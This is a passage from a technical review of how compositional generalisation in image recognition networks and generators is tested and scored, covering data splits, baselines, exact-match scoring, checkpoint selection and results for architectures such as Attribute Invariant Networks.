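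Camposampiero and colleagues did this too. Their main text gives the excluded share as about 60% in one place and 40% in another, but the appendix shows that they aimed to train on about 60% of each dataset and test on the rest. It also lists the thresholds, which differ for each *c*. I-RAVEN has ten colours, six sizes and five shapes. They marked one value of each attribute for *c* = 0, four colours, three sizes and two shapes for *c* = 1, and seven colours, four sizes and four shapes for *c* = 2. This put 180, 180 and 188 of the 300 combinations into training, or 60%, 60% and 63%.

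Training shares were less even in other datasets. Camposampiero and colleagues write that the size and variety of the training data stay fixed as *c* changes, but their thresholds for CLEVR give training shares of 19% for *c* = 0, 61% for *c* = 1 and 81% for *c* = 3. Better thresholds could not have fixed the shares for *c* = 0 or *c* = 3. For *c* = 0, each attribute has to lose at least one value, and material has only two, so removing one excludes half of the data. For *c* = 3, they had already marked all but one value of each attribute, and marking the last would have left that attribute with no unmarked values. In Shapes3D, the training share is 48% for *c* = 0 and 57% to 62% for the other splits.

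The CLEVR training sets grow as *c* rises, so CLEVR scores mix the effect of similarity with the effect of more training data. I-RAVEN allows a cleaner comparison, but its *c* = 1 score still mostly reflects short distances, because 96 of the 120 held-out combinations are at distance 1 and only 24 are at distance 2.

### Validation data

Accuracy on new combinations can rise and fall during training, so the researcher must choose which version of the network to keep. Camposampiero and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images to make this choice. These images show only training combinations, so the choice uses no information from the test set.

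They also tried choosing networks by accuracy on one extra held-out combination. In their pair-wise experiments, this worked slightly worse than using ordinary validation images, even though a held-out combination might seem closer to the real test. Networks chosen this way were on average 9.97 percentage points below the best test accuracy they had reached during training, compared with 9.26 points for networks chosen using ordinary validation images.

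Uselis and colleagues instead chose the version that did best on the test set itself, to give the networks the most favourable conditions. This makes the networks' failures more convincing, but it overstates their successes, because nobody using a network in practice could choose it that way.

### Checklist

1. Check that every value occurs in training. On a complete grid, the orthotopic algorithm ensures this for any *c* of at least 1, provided that each attribute keeps one unmarked value. On incomplete data it may not. Camposampiero and colleagues illustrate the removal step with five items: (0,3,2), (2,4,0), (3,4,2), (1,1,1) and (1,3,2). They mark values from 2 upwards on the first attribute and from 1 upwards on the second, which removes (2,4,0) and (3,4,2). The remaining items have no 2 or 3 on the first attribute, no 4 on the second and no 0 on the third. That does no harm in an illustration,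 but a real test built this way would measure value extrapolation.

2. Compare the sizes of the training sets, and count how often each value occurs. Two splits can have equally many training images and still differ in balance. In the 64-combination grid with *c* = 1, each low value appears in 12 training combinations and each high value in only 4. The combinations at distance 2 consist entirely of the rarer values, so rarity could explain part of any drop in accuracy. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) describes a similar imbalance in dSprites, where holding out the right-hand squares leaves squares half as common as the other shapes. Its remedy is to show the remaining squares more often, although they still vary less in position. In the 64-combination grid this can't fully work. Equal frequency would require an average of one and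 a half high values per training image, and no training image has more than one. Marking only one value in four would bring the required average down to three quarters, which is possible.

3. Try several placements of the held-out region. One held-out combination may be hard to recognise for its own reasons. *Complexity Induction* (2026) uses three shapes and four colours and runs its tests twice, once without red circles and yellow triangles and once without green circles and blue triangles. Montero and colleagues also tried a region in the middle of the picture. In the 64-combination grid with *c* = 1, marking the lower two values instead of the upper two exactly swaps the training and test sets. Two runs then test every combination once, and each value takes a turn at being common and at being rare.

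4. Compute the distances after making the split. The share of combinations held out is a poor substitute. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reserves a fixed 20% of combinations for testing and trains on 80%, 40% or 20% of all combinations, so the test stays the same while the training set shrinks. For Super-CLEVR, a dataset with many attributes, even the 20% training set was too easy, and networks did as well as on familiar combinations. The training shares for that dataset had to come down to 10%, 5% and 1%. The study's explanation is that not all of the attributes matter equally for the questions. Computing the distance of each held-out combination, as Lan and colleagues did for their time series, can reveal before training whether a test set is mostly close to the training data. The number of combinations at each distance matters as well.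 The eight combinations at distance 2 in the 64-combination grid use only six values, and each value appears in four of them, so a single value that is hard to see could spoil half of the results at that distance.

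## Scoring the tests to tell composition from interpolation

Exact-match accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gets every attribute right, and per-attribute accuracy is the share for which it gets a given attribute right. Plotting either score against concept distance gives an accuracy-by-distance curve. These curves are easier to interpret once we have worked out what a few simple learners would score, because we know exactly how those learners work.

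### Three idealised learners

All three learners train on the *c* = 1 split of the 64-combination grid of size, brightness and position. The split's test set has 24 combinations with two high values, at distance 1, and 8 combinations with three high values, at distance 2.

The separate reader recognises each attribute with accuracy *p*, whatever the other attributes are. If its errors are independent, its exact-match accuracy is *p*³. This does not depend on distance, so the curve is flat. For *p* = 0.95, exact-match accuracy is 0.857 with independent errors. Without independence, it could range from 0.85, if no image had more than one error, to 0.95, if all the errors fell on the same images.

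The copier finds the nearest training combination and repeats its labels. A held-out combination never occurs in training, so the copier always gets at least one label wrong and its exact-match score is zero at every distance. But it still gets two of the three attributes right at distance 1 and one of the three at distance 2.

Real networks may well behave like this. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), a network can give an output it never gave in training only if its internal code for the test image differs from the code of every training image in every layer. Training penalises the network for giving the same code to two training images that need different outputs, but not for giving a test image the same code as a training image. Separating the codes of two training images can even make one of them match the code of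 a test image. Test images therefore tend to receive the outputs of training images.

The joint storer has one code for each pair of size and brightness values and a separate code for position. It is perfect on any pair that occurred in training. At distance 1, 8 of the 24 combinations have high size and high brightness, a pairing that never occurred in training. The joint storer fails on these 8 and gets the other 16 right, for a score of 67%. At distance 2, all 8 combinations contain the missing pairing, so it scores 0%. On the *c* = 2 split, training includes high size with high brightness at low positions, and the joint storer scores 100%.

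| Learner | Exact match, distance 1 | Exact match, distance 2 | Attributes right, distance 1 | Attributes right, distance 2 | Exact match, *c* = 2 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reader (*p* = 0.95) | 86% | 86% | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Copier | 0% | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Joint storer | 67% | 0% | 89% | 67% | 100% |

The joint storer's per-attribute scores depend on how it answers an unknown pair. The scores in the table are for a storer that picks a familiar pair sharing one value with the unknown pair. If it got both values wrong, the scores would be 78% and 33%, and 33% is also the copier's score at distance 2.

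A high, flat curve suggests composition, and a falling one suggests joint storage or copying, although the copier's exact-match curve is also flat, at zero. Lan and colleagues summarise each of their time-series generators by subtracting its accuracy on the closest fifth of the test items from its accuracy on the farthest fifth. The same difference, computed from exact match on the grid, would be zero for both the separate reader and the copier, so the height of the curve matters as well as its slope.

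Comparing per-attribute accuracy with exact match distinguishes the copier from a separate reader. A separate reader that got each attribute right 67% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right about 30% of the time (0.67³). The copier gets the same share of attributes right but never all three, because at distance 1 it always gets exactly one wrong.

The researcher has to break the results down by pair to expose the joint storer. At distance 1, it scores 0% when size and brightness are the two high attributes and 100% for the other two pairs, which an average would hide. Uselis and colleagues choose their networks by average accuracy over two attributes, but when they tested three values per attribute with two training combinations each, accuracy on unseen combinations fell much more for some attributes than for others. In every dataset, it fell by no more than 17% for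 at least one attribute, but for the digit in a set of coloured digits it fell by about 78%.

### The nearest-combination baseline

The copier's score, called the nearest-combination baseline, depends only on the labels, so a researcher can calculate it before training any network. For a recognition network it is only a reference score, because finding the nearest combination requires the true labels, which the network has to predict. A usable version would find the training image with the most similar pixels or internal code and copy its labels.

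For a generator, the labels are the input, so the baseline can itself be a working generator. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, built such a baseline for language models that write reviews with a requested sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. The language model receives the request as a list of numbers, called a concept code, which a small network predicts from the four labels. The baseline instead uses the average code of the training combination with the smallest Hamming distance to the request.

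| Language model | Held out | Nearest combination | Predicted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 1 of 40 combinations | 46.6% | 55.2% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | half of the combinations | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 1 of 40 combinations | 66.9% | 76.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2 (1 billion parameters) | half of the combinations | 64.0% | 69.5% |

The scores are averages over the four attributes on held-out combinations, and guessing would give 42.5%. With half of the combinations held out, GPT-2 with predicted codes scores 13.4 points above guessing. The baseline scores 10.8 points above guessing by copying, so most of GPT-2's gain is not evidence of recombination.

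The table also shows why it helps to run the baseline as well as calculate it. A perfect copy of a neighbour at distance 1 has three of four attributes right, or 75%, and LLaMA's 76.4% is barely higher. But LLaMA also makes mistakes on familiar combinations, and these lower the baseline's score too. The baseline reaches only 66.9% when it uses the same language model, so the predicted codes beat copying by 9.5 points.

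A majority vote among the nearest training combinations is a stronger similarity-based method than copying a single neighbour. On the grid, each combination at distance 1 has four nearest training combinations. For each of the two high attributes, two of the four have the correct value and the other two have different low values. The vote therefore gets every attribute right and scores 100%, so a perfect score at distance 1 on this grid is no evidence against interpolation. At distance 2 there are twelve nearest combinations, and the vote on every attribute is a three-way tie between the correct value and the two low ones. Breaking ties at random gives an exact-match rate of 1/27, or about 4%.

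### A baseline that looks up rules

The right simple baseline depends on the task. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) used all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 as addition problems. Adding in columns requires 200 local rules, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry, such as "7 plus 5 with no carry gives 2 and carries 1". The baseline stores the rules that occur in the training sums and looks them up for the test sums. A second version also treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* as the same.

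| Split | What training lacks | Look-up | Look-up with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% held out | nothing | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Units pairs | some pairs of units digits | 0.000 | 0.850 |
| Tens and carry | some combinations of tens digits and carry | 0.000 | 0.701 |
| Carry chains | carries that continue across columns | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Order | some sums in one of their two orders | 0.091 | 1.000 |

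A network that scored 100% on the random split would only have matched a look-up table. The second version needed only one added assumption to score 100% on the order split, which is structured, so a single baseline may not show how easy a test is.

In every split, the plain look-up's accuracy equals its coverage of the local rules, so it fails because rules are missing. A new pair of digits is an unseen combination if the parts of a sum are digits, but it is closer to an unseen value if the parts are whole column rules. In the second case, a network's failure on the pair is weak evidence about its ability to recombine parts.

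Shintani avoids this problem in the main experiment by training on all 10,000 two-digit sums, which supply all 200 rules, and testing on three-digit sums. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, got 92% of the two-digit sums right but only 0.02% of the three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds. Adding a leading zero to the numbers in the two-digit sums, so that 49+07 became 049+007, reduced its accuracy on them to 0.08%, so part of the failure came from the new layout rather than the arithmetic.

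### What a curve cannot show

Different mechanisms can produce the same curve. Suppose a researcher trains three networks on the grid, and two behave like the voter and one like the copier. Their average exact match is 67% at distance 1 and about 2% at distance 2. These scores are almost the same as the joint storer's, although none of the three networks stores size and brightness jointly.

A separate reader's accuracy can also fall with distance if it reads high values, which are rarer in training, less accurately than low ones. If it reads low values perfectly and high values with 80% accuracy, it scores 0.8² = 64% at distance 1 and 0.8³ = 51% at distance 2. Testing on new images of training combinations can help identify this case, because the separate reader would score only 80% on those with one high value, whereas the joint storer would get them all right.

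This check is limited because a real network could read high values perfectly when they occur alone, as in training, but badly when they occur together. Its answers would then look like those of a network that stores attributes jointly, and the researcher would have to examine its internal codes to learn more.

### How exact match produces sudden rises

Exact match requires every attribute to be right, so it rises slowly at first and then quickly as per-attribute accuracy improves. The table's values are calculated for attributes with equal accuracy and independent errors.

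| Per-attribute accuracy | Exact match, 3 attributes | 6 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

With ten attributes, raising accuracy on each attribute from 50% to 70% adds 3 points to exact match, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. The columns also show that exact-match scores are not comparable between datasets with different numbers of attributes. Camposampiero and colleagues use exact match as their main score on datasets with three to six attributes. A reader with 95% accuracy on each attribute would score 86% with three attributes and 74% with six.

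The rise is sharper if one attribute is learned later than the others. When a generator gets shape and size right but always draws the wrong colour, exact match is zero and the average accuracy over the three attributes is 67%. If it then learns colour, exact match goes from 0% to 100% while the average gains only 33 points. Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden rise in their image generators by this effect.

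They also give a toy model of the timing. A network learns each of *n* abilities with probability *p* per time step, independently of the others, and never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

*P*(*n*) = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

Okawa and colleagues take *n*, the number of abilities required, to be the concept distance. If a network learns each ability independently with probability *p* = 0.1 per step, the probability that it has learned all of them reaches 90% after 22 steps for one ability, 29 for two and 44 for ten. After 20 steps, the probability is 88% for one ability and 77% for two. So if training stops early, performance falls with concept distance even for a network that learns every ability separately.

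Exact match can also hide partial progress. Shintani gave a small transformer extra sums chosen to correct its handling of carries. On three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, exact match rose only from 0% to 3.3%, but the share of cases with the top two digits right rose from 0.02% to 68.9%. Exact match stayed low because the network got the lower two digits right in only 4.8% of those cases.

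Checking whether each image has every attribute right is safer than multiplying the per-attribute accuracies. Okawa and colleagues describe their score in the main text as a product of three probabilities, but the formula in their appendix counts an image only if all three attributes are right. These two scores can differ a lot. Suppose a generator that should draw small blue triangles draws small red triangles half the time and small blue circles the other half. Colour and shape are each right in 50% of the images and size in all of them, so the product of the accuracies is 25%. But no image has all three attributes right, so the exact-match score is zero, and the generator may just be copying its training examples.

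Researchers have had a similar dispute about abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recounts the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing scores create these jumps. On arithmetic, accuracy rises abruptly, but the number of wrong symbols in the answer falls smoothly. The survey objects that counting wrong symbols measures how similar the answer looks to the correct one rather than whether the arithmetic is right.

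Another weakness of gradual scores is that they can improve when a model has learned nothing relevant, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors in a model's stated probabilities. On questions with four equally common answers, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is better, although neither uses the question.

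Some jumps remain under gradual scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group with high accuracy and a group with low accuracy. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a gradual score, the network's largest error on any single symbol of the answer. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore exaggerate a jump without being its only cause. Plotting the score for each attribute next to exact match helps distinguish real jumps from those produced by the scoring, because a real jump should also appear in at least one attribute.

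### Chance levels

The chance level depends on the score and on the number of values per attribute. With four equally likely values, as on the grid, a random guess is right 25% of the time on one attribute and 1.6% on all three. With two, as in Okawa and colleagues' images, chance is 50% and 12.5%. The copier's per-attribute score of 33% at distance 2 is therefore above chance on the grid but would be below chance on their images.

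When attributes have different numbers of values, the chance level for average accuracy is the mean of the attributes' chance levels. Bing and Shao's reviews have five cuisines and two options for each of the other three attributes, so the chance level is (50 + 50 + 20 + 50)/4 = 42.5%.

Chance accuracy can also fall with distance. On the grid's *c* = 1 split, each low value appears in 37.5% of the training combinations and each high value in 12.5%. A learner that ignores the image and guesses values in these proportions gets 21% of attributes right at distance 1, where two of the three values are high, and 12.5% at distance 2, where all three are high.

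### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network from one moment in training. In the experiments by Camposampiero and colleagues described earlier, test accuracy was about nine points lower when they chose checkpoints by accuracy on training combinations rather than on the test set. A difference of that size between two papers could therefore come entirely from how checkpoints were chosen.

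The choice of checkpoint can change the shape of a curve as well as its height. Three quarters of the held-out combinations in the grid's *c* = 1 split are at distance 1. Suppose one checkpoint scores 90% at distance 1 and 10% at distance 2, and a later one scores 75% and 50%. Their overall test scores are 70% and 69%, so choosing by overall test score selects the first checkpoint, which has the steeper curve. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each distance would give 90% and 50%, a curve that neither checkpoint produces.

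Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on training combinations can select one too early, because many checkpoints may have near-perfect accuracy on those combinations, and the earliest may come before the network has learned the distant ones. Camposampiero and colleagues also tried a weighted mixture of accuracy on training combinations and on one extra held-out combination, but it did no better than accuracy on training combinations alone. A researcher can fix the selection rule in advance, use one checkpoint for all distances and plot accuracy at each distance throughout training. The best test score is still useful as an upper limit if the researcher labels it as one.

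### How many runs

Training the same network twice from different random starting points, or seeds, can give very different results on unseen combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues used three seeds in their main experiments, and their error bars combine variation between seeds with variation between models of the same family. Shintani used five seeds for most experiments and ten for the last one.

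Three runs are too few if networks tend either to succeed or to fail. If half of all runs succeed, three runs have a 25% chance of all giving the same result, which would hide the variation. If only a fifth succeed, the chance that every run fails is 51% with three runs and 11% with ten.

An average can also describe a network that hardly ever occurs. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of copies scored near 0% on the questions because they had not learned the answer format, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Averaging the two groups would give a score typical of neither. Drawing one curve per run avoids this problem and would also separate the two voters and the copier in the earlier example.

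Training with more random seeds does not make up for having few test combinations, because testing a hundred networks on the same eight combinations at distance 2 still only measures performance on those eight.

### Errors in the automatic scorer

A recognition network outputs labels, which a program can compare with the correct ones. An image generator's output must first be labelled by another network, which can make errors of its own. Okawa and colleagues' scoring networks were right on all test images from the synthetic dataset. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they were right 96% of the time for gender, 86% for smiling and 95% for hair colour. If these errors are independent, even a perfect generator would be scored as correct on all three attributes for only about 78% of images (0.96 × 0.86 × 0.95).

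For an attribute with two values, the researcher can correct the measured accuracy for the scorer's errors. If the scorer is right with probability *s* and the generator with probability *a*, the measured accuracy is *m* = *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*), so *a* = (*m* + *s* − 1)/(2*s* − 1). A measured 80% for smiling would correspond to a true accuracy of about 92%. The correction assumes that the scorer is equally accurate for both values and as accurate on generated images as on photographs.

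The scorer may also have trouble with unseen combinations. Okawa and colleagues trained their scorer on the generator's own training data. If a scorer has never seen a small blue triangle, it may misread a correct drawing of one, and measured accuracy will then fall with distance even if the generator is perfect. Training the scorer on real images of all the combinations, including the held-out ones, avoids this without giving the generator any extra information.

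The number of generated images also limits precision. Okawa and colleagues scored 50 images for each combination, and their eight-combination graph has only one combination at distance 2. If half of a combination's images are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

Bing and Shao found that a scorer can make a failed generator look successful. Their single held-out combination was negative sentiment, male, American cuisine and present tense. One of the methods they tested produced garbled text, but the scorer still assigned it a label for each attribute. These labels tended to be negative, male, present tense and a cuisine other than American, so three of the four defaults happened to be correct. With LLaMA, the method averaged 64% on the held-out combination over five runs, compared with 41% on the 39 combinations seen in training, where the defaults matched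 no better than chance. Bing and Shao consider the split that holds out half of the combinations more reliable, because no single set of default labels can match them all.

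## Results for image recognition networks

Early studies tested whether a network can recombine attributes if its internal code represents them separately. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero, Ludwig and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and redraw the image from it. The easiest test held out one combination of all the attributes, a harder one held out a range of combinations, and the hardest required value extrapolation. The networks passed only the easiest test, however well their codes separated the attributes. They still failed the harder two when the researchers replaced the learned code with the true attribute values.

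In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero and colleagues traced the failures partly to the encoder, the half of the network that produces the code. The encoder gave unseen combinations the wrong codes. When a network succeeded, either the test had excluded too little or the held-out attributes affected separate parts of the image.

Schott and colleagues tested recognition directly by training more than 2,000 networks, using 17 methods and four image sets, to output a number for each attribute. All the methods performed poorly on the splits for unseen combinations, in-between values and extrapolation, and did worse on realistic images than on artificial ones. But a corner split only reaches distance 1, so these results could not show how accuracy changes as combinations get farther from the training data.

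### Eighteen networks on 25 splits

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks, most of them for pair-wise tests. For the orthotopic tests, they trained 18 kinds of network on 25 splits with three seeds each, for a total of 1,350 runs. The splits cover six datasets and every similarity index *c* from 0 to one less than the number of attributes.

The simplest network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no structure specific to images. ResNet, WideResNet, DenseNet and the more recent ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Swin is a transformer that divides the image into patches and compares them. Three of the 18 networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and one had separate weights for each attribute.

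At *c* = 0, every network averaged 0.00% accuracy on every dataset, except for one ConvNeXt that reached 0.01% on Cars3D. This was almost inevitable, because every test image at *c* = 0 has an unseen attribute value and exact match requires every attribute to be correct, so these scores are not evidence of whether the networks can recombine values they have seen.

Most networks were almost perfect on new images of combinations seen in training. The main exceptions were the MLP on MPI3D, where it got less than a third of these images right, and all the networks on Cars3D, where the best score on the *c* = 1 split was 94.6%.

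### Between the two ends

ResNet-18, the smallest of the ResNets, is typical of how accuracy changed between these extremes. The table gives its exact-match accuracy on held-out combinations.

| Dataset | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 21% | 87% | 98% | – | – |
| Shapes3D | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| MPI3D | 42% | 56% | 95% | 66% | 96% |
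| CLEVR | 25% | 45% | 72% | – | – |
| Cars3D | 34% | 51% | – | – | – |
| I-RAVEN | 11% | 18% | – | – | – |

On dSprites and Shapes3D, accuracy rose sharply from *c* = 1 to *c* = 2. Excluding the MLP, the pre-trained networks and the network with separate weights, it rose from 74–88% to at least 98.8% on Shapes3D and from 19–56% to 79–100% on dSprites. The joint storer would produce this pattern.

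Camposampiero and colleagues give one score per split, not one per distance, but the Shapes3D score implies that ResNet-18 got some combinations beyond distance 1 right. By their thresholds, 68% of the held-out combinations in the *c* = 1 split are at distance 1. Even if ResNet-18 got all of these right, it would need to get more than half of the rest right to reach 85%. On MPI3D, 66% of the held-out combinations are at distance 1, so a network could score 42% even if it got every combination at a greater distance wrong.

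The results on the other datasets show no such break. ResNet-18 scored only 18% on I-RAVEN at *c* = 2, where a network could succeed by encoding any two attributes jointly. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that networks sometimes have trouble recombining even entangled information.

MPI3D also breaks the expected order, since accuracy is much higher at *c* = 3 than at *c* = 4. Most of the other networks had the same dip. The amount of training data offers a likely explanation. The listed thresholds imply these training shares:

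| MPI3D | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations in training | 54% | 63% | 74% | 59% | 71% |
| ResNet-18 accuracy | 42% | 56% | 95% | 66% | 96% |

The two splits with the most training combinations have by far the highest scores. Similarity also seems to matter, because accuracy is ten points higher at *c* = 4 than at *c* = 2, even though *c* = 4 has a slightly smaller training share. But Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the effect of *c* entirely to similarity, which is hard to accept for MPI3D.

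On I-RAVEN, where the training share barely changes, going from *c* = 1 to *c* = 2 raised ResNet-101's test accuracy from 34% to 59% and ResNet-152's from 40% to 64%. But Swin-tiny's fell from 28% to 2%, although it still fitted its training data almost perfectly. So a higher *c* usually makes the test easier, but not for every network.

Some low averages come from failed training. On I-RAVEN at *c* = 2, ConvNeXt-base scored 0% on its own training images, so its test score of 0% doesn't show how well it handles unseen combinations. A smaller ConvNeXt averaged 33% on its training images, which is consistent with one successful run and two failed ones.

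The best ordinary network differed between datasets. DenseNet-161 had the highest *c* = 1 score of the ordinary networks on MPI3D (58%) but got only 7% on I-RAVEN, where ConvNeXt-small led with 45%. A researcher who tested on only one of these datasets could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which design recombines attributes better.

### Pair-wise tests and harder pairs

Accuracy averaged 11.6 points lower on the orthotopic *c* = 1 splits than in the pair-wise tests. The networks ranked in broadly the same order, with MLPs lowest and networks with separate weights highest. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that orthotopic splits remove more training data and require networks to get more attributes right.

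The second reason alone could produce a gap of this size, since 90% accuracy on each attribute gives an exact match of 81% with two attributes but 59% with five. The two kinds of test also used different attributes. For MPI3D, the pair-wise tests included object size and left out the two arm positions. Some networks did better on the orthotopic split, such as DenseNet-161, which scored 58% there and 50% on the pair-wise tests.

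Pair-wise testing shows which pairs of attributes are difficult. Held-out combinations of shape and size were difficult for nearly every network in dSprites, MPI3D and I-RAVEN, while combinations of object colour and size were easy in Shapes3D. All these combinations are at distance 1, so distance can't explain the difference. Camposampiero and colleagues suspect that shape and size interact in how they determine the image, which would make them hard to identify separately.

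On dSprites, the pair-wise test used only shape and size. Most ordinary networks got 100% on familiar combinations and exactly 0% on held-out ones. A copier would get the same exact-match score, but so would a network that always got one attribute right and the other wrong for some other reason. The test is also very small, because shape and size make only 18 combinations, and holding out about 10% of them leaves roughly two to test on.

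### Training for longer

Neural networks sometimes memorise their training data first and learn a general solution much later, which researchers call grokking. To test whether this happens with unseen combinations, Camposampiero and colleagues trained ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as many steps on selected pairs from dSprites, I-RAVEN and Cars3D. For Cars3D, they increased the number of passes through the training data from 250 to 60,000.

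Accuracy on unseen combinations did not jump late in training. The network settled on an imperfect solution for car orientation and type. With the other two Cars3D pairs, and with dSprites and I-RAVEN, it became unstable even on new images of familiar combinations. The experiment used one architecture and two seeds, and also changed the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. The results make insufficient training an unlikely explanation for ResNet-101's failures, but they can't rule out late learning in other networks.

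A smaller design change had a larger effect. Many networks replace negative signals with zero between layers. Camposampiero and colleagues instead let the networks learn how much of the negative signal to keep, which improved ResNet-50 by 13 points on average in pair-wise tests. But both ConvNeXts got slightly worse, and the DenseNets had mixed results.

### Separate weights for each attribute

An ordinary recognition network has one body, which turns the image into an internal code, and a separate output layer for each attribute. Training for colour and for shape both change this body, so nothing prevents it from storing the two attributes jointly.

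The most direct alternative is to train a complete network for each attribute. Camposampiero and colleagues call this an explicitly disentangled architecture, and their version improves on a design by Madan and colleagues (2022). For shape, size and colour, it uses three ResNet-18s. Each receives the whole image but is trained on the label for only one attribute, so errors on shape never change the colour network's weights. The three outputs are combined to give the predicted combination.

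Their version also specifies in advance which values are similar. Each network turns the image into a vector and picks the value whose fixed reference vector is closest. Neighbouring sizes have similar reference vectors, while car types have more distinct ones. This raised accuracy considerably on dSprites, made little difference on most other datasets and slightly lowered accuracy on MPI3D. It produced no correct answers at *c* = 0.

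At *c* = 1, using a separate network for each attribute raised accuracy from 21% to 61% on dSprites and from 85% to 96% on Shapes3D, compared with a single ResNet-18. Averaged over the datasets, separate networks were 21 points ahead of ConvNeXt, the strongest ordinary family. However, each additional attribute requires another full network. Camposampiero and colleagues give the overhead as 300% to 600% for three to six attributes, but this appears to be the total size relative to one network, since the increase would be 200% to 500%.

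### Attribute Invariant Networks

Camposampiero and colleagues designed Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs) to get most of this benefit at a lower cost. An AIN processes an image in three steps:

1. A small encoder for each attribute turns the image into a representation for that attribute. In the experiments, this encoder was just the first convolutional layer.
2. A large shared body processes each representation separately, using the same weights every time.
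3. A separate output layer for each attribute predicts its value.

The name refers to the property that the design is meant to encourage. If *f*ᵢ is the output for attribute *i*, and *g* is a change to another attribute of image *x*, then *f*ᵢ should be invariant to the change:

*f*ᵢ(*g*·*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*)

For example, painting a cube red should not affect the output for shape.

Camposampiero and colleagues prove the weaker claim that an error on one attribute never changes the encoder of another. They acknowledge that this does not make the outputs invariant. In the 64-combination grid with *c* = 1, no training image shows an object that is both large and bright. A network trained only on brightness can therefore learn that large objects are dark, and it will then misread large bright ones. Separating the weights completely does not remove this shortcut, which may be one reason why even separate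 networks make many errors.

The table compares the three designs on four of the datasets, all with *c* = 1 and ResNet-18 as the basis.

| Dataset | Single network | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Reported parameter overhead | 0% | 6.4% to 16% | 300% to 600% |

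Across all datasets, AINs scored an average of 23.4 points higher than the single network. They matched separate networks on CLEVR and came close on Cars3D, but on MPI3D they closed less than half of the gap between the single network and separate networks. An ordinary DenseNet-161 also scored higher than the AIN on MPI3D, at 58% compared with 54%.

The AIN's extra parameters are too few to explain its gains. On I-RAVEN, the much larger ResNet-152 reached 40%, compared with 66% for the AIN. Sharing the body across attributes saves parameters but not computation, because the body has to process a separate representation for each attribute. An AIN with six attributes therefore runs most of the network six times per image.

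### Do the labels make it too easy?

Both remedies need a list of the attributes and a label for each one. It is fair to object that the researcher has then solved much of the problem, because deciding that an image consists of a shape, a size and a colour is part of learning to see compositionally. Separate networks don't even have to combine the attributes, because the correct answer is just a list of their outputs.

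However, the single networks had the same labels and still did worse, so labels alone are not enough and keeping the weights separate does help. Even with every attribute labelled and a separate network for each, accuracy at *c* = 1 was only 47% on Cars3D and 54% on CLEVR.

In another experiment, Camposampiero and colleagues corrupted two labels in 10% of the MPI3D training images and removed all labels for colour and horizontal position. At *c* = 1, separate networks scored 71%, the AIN 47% and an ordinary ResNet-50 38%, so the advantage persisted despite some noise and missing labels. But the networks only had to predict the attributes that still had labels, so the experiment does not show that they could discover colour or position on their own. It also remains unclear how to divide the weights for ordinary photographs, where nobody has a complete list of attributes.

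### Pre-training lowered accuracy

Three of the networks, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, were tested in two versions, one trained from scratch and one pre-trained to classify ImageNet photographs. At *c* = 1, the pre-trained version did worse in all 18 comparisons (three networks on six datasets). The table gives the average for the three networks.

| Dataset | From scratch | Pre-trained |
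|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 35% | 12% |
| Shapes3D | 78% | 65% |
| MPI3D | 48% | 25% |
| CLEVR | 34% | 12% |
| Cars3D | 36% | 9% |
| I-RAVEN | 26% | 5% |

On Cars3D, pre-training also lowered accuracy on new images of familiar combinations, from about 92% to 64%, so recombination was not the only problem there. On the other datasets, the pre-trained networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations and fell behind only on held-out ones.

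### Pre-training on PUG images

In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They used PUG, a collection of photorealistic computer-generated images that each show one or two animals, from 32 kinds, in front of one of ten backgrounds. They made three splits, which held out pairings of animals with backgrounds, textures, or other animals.

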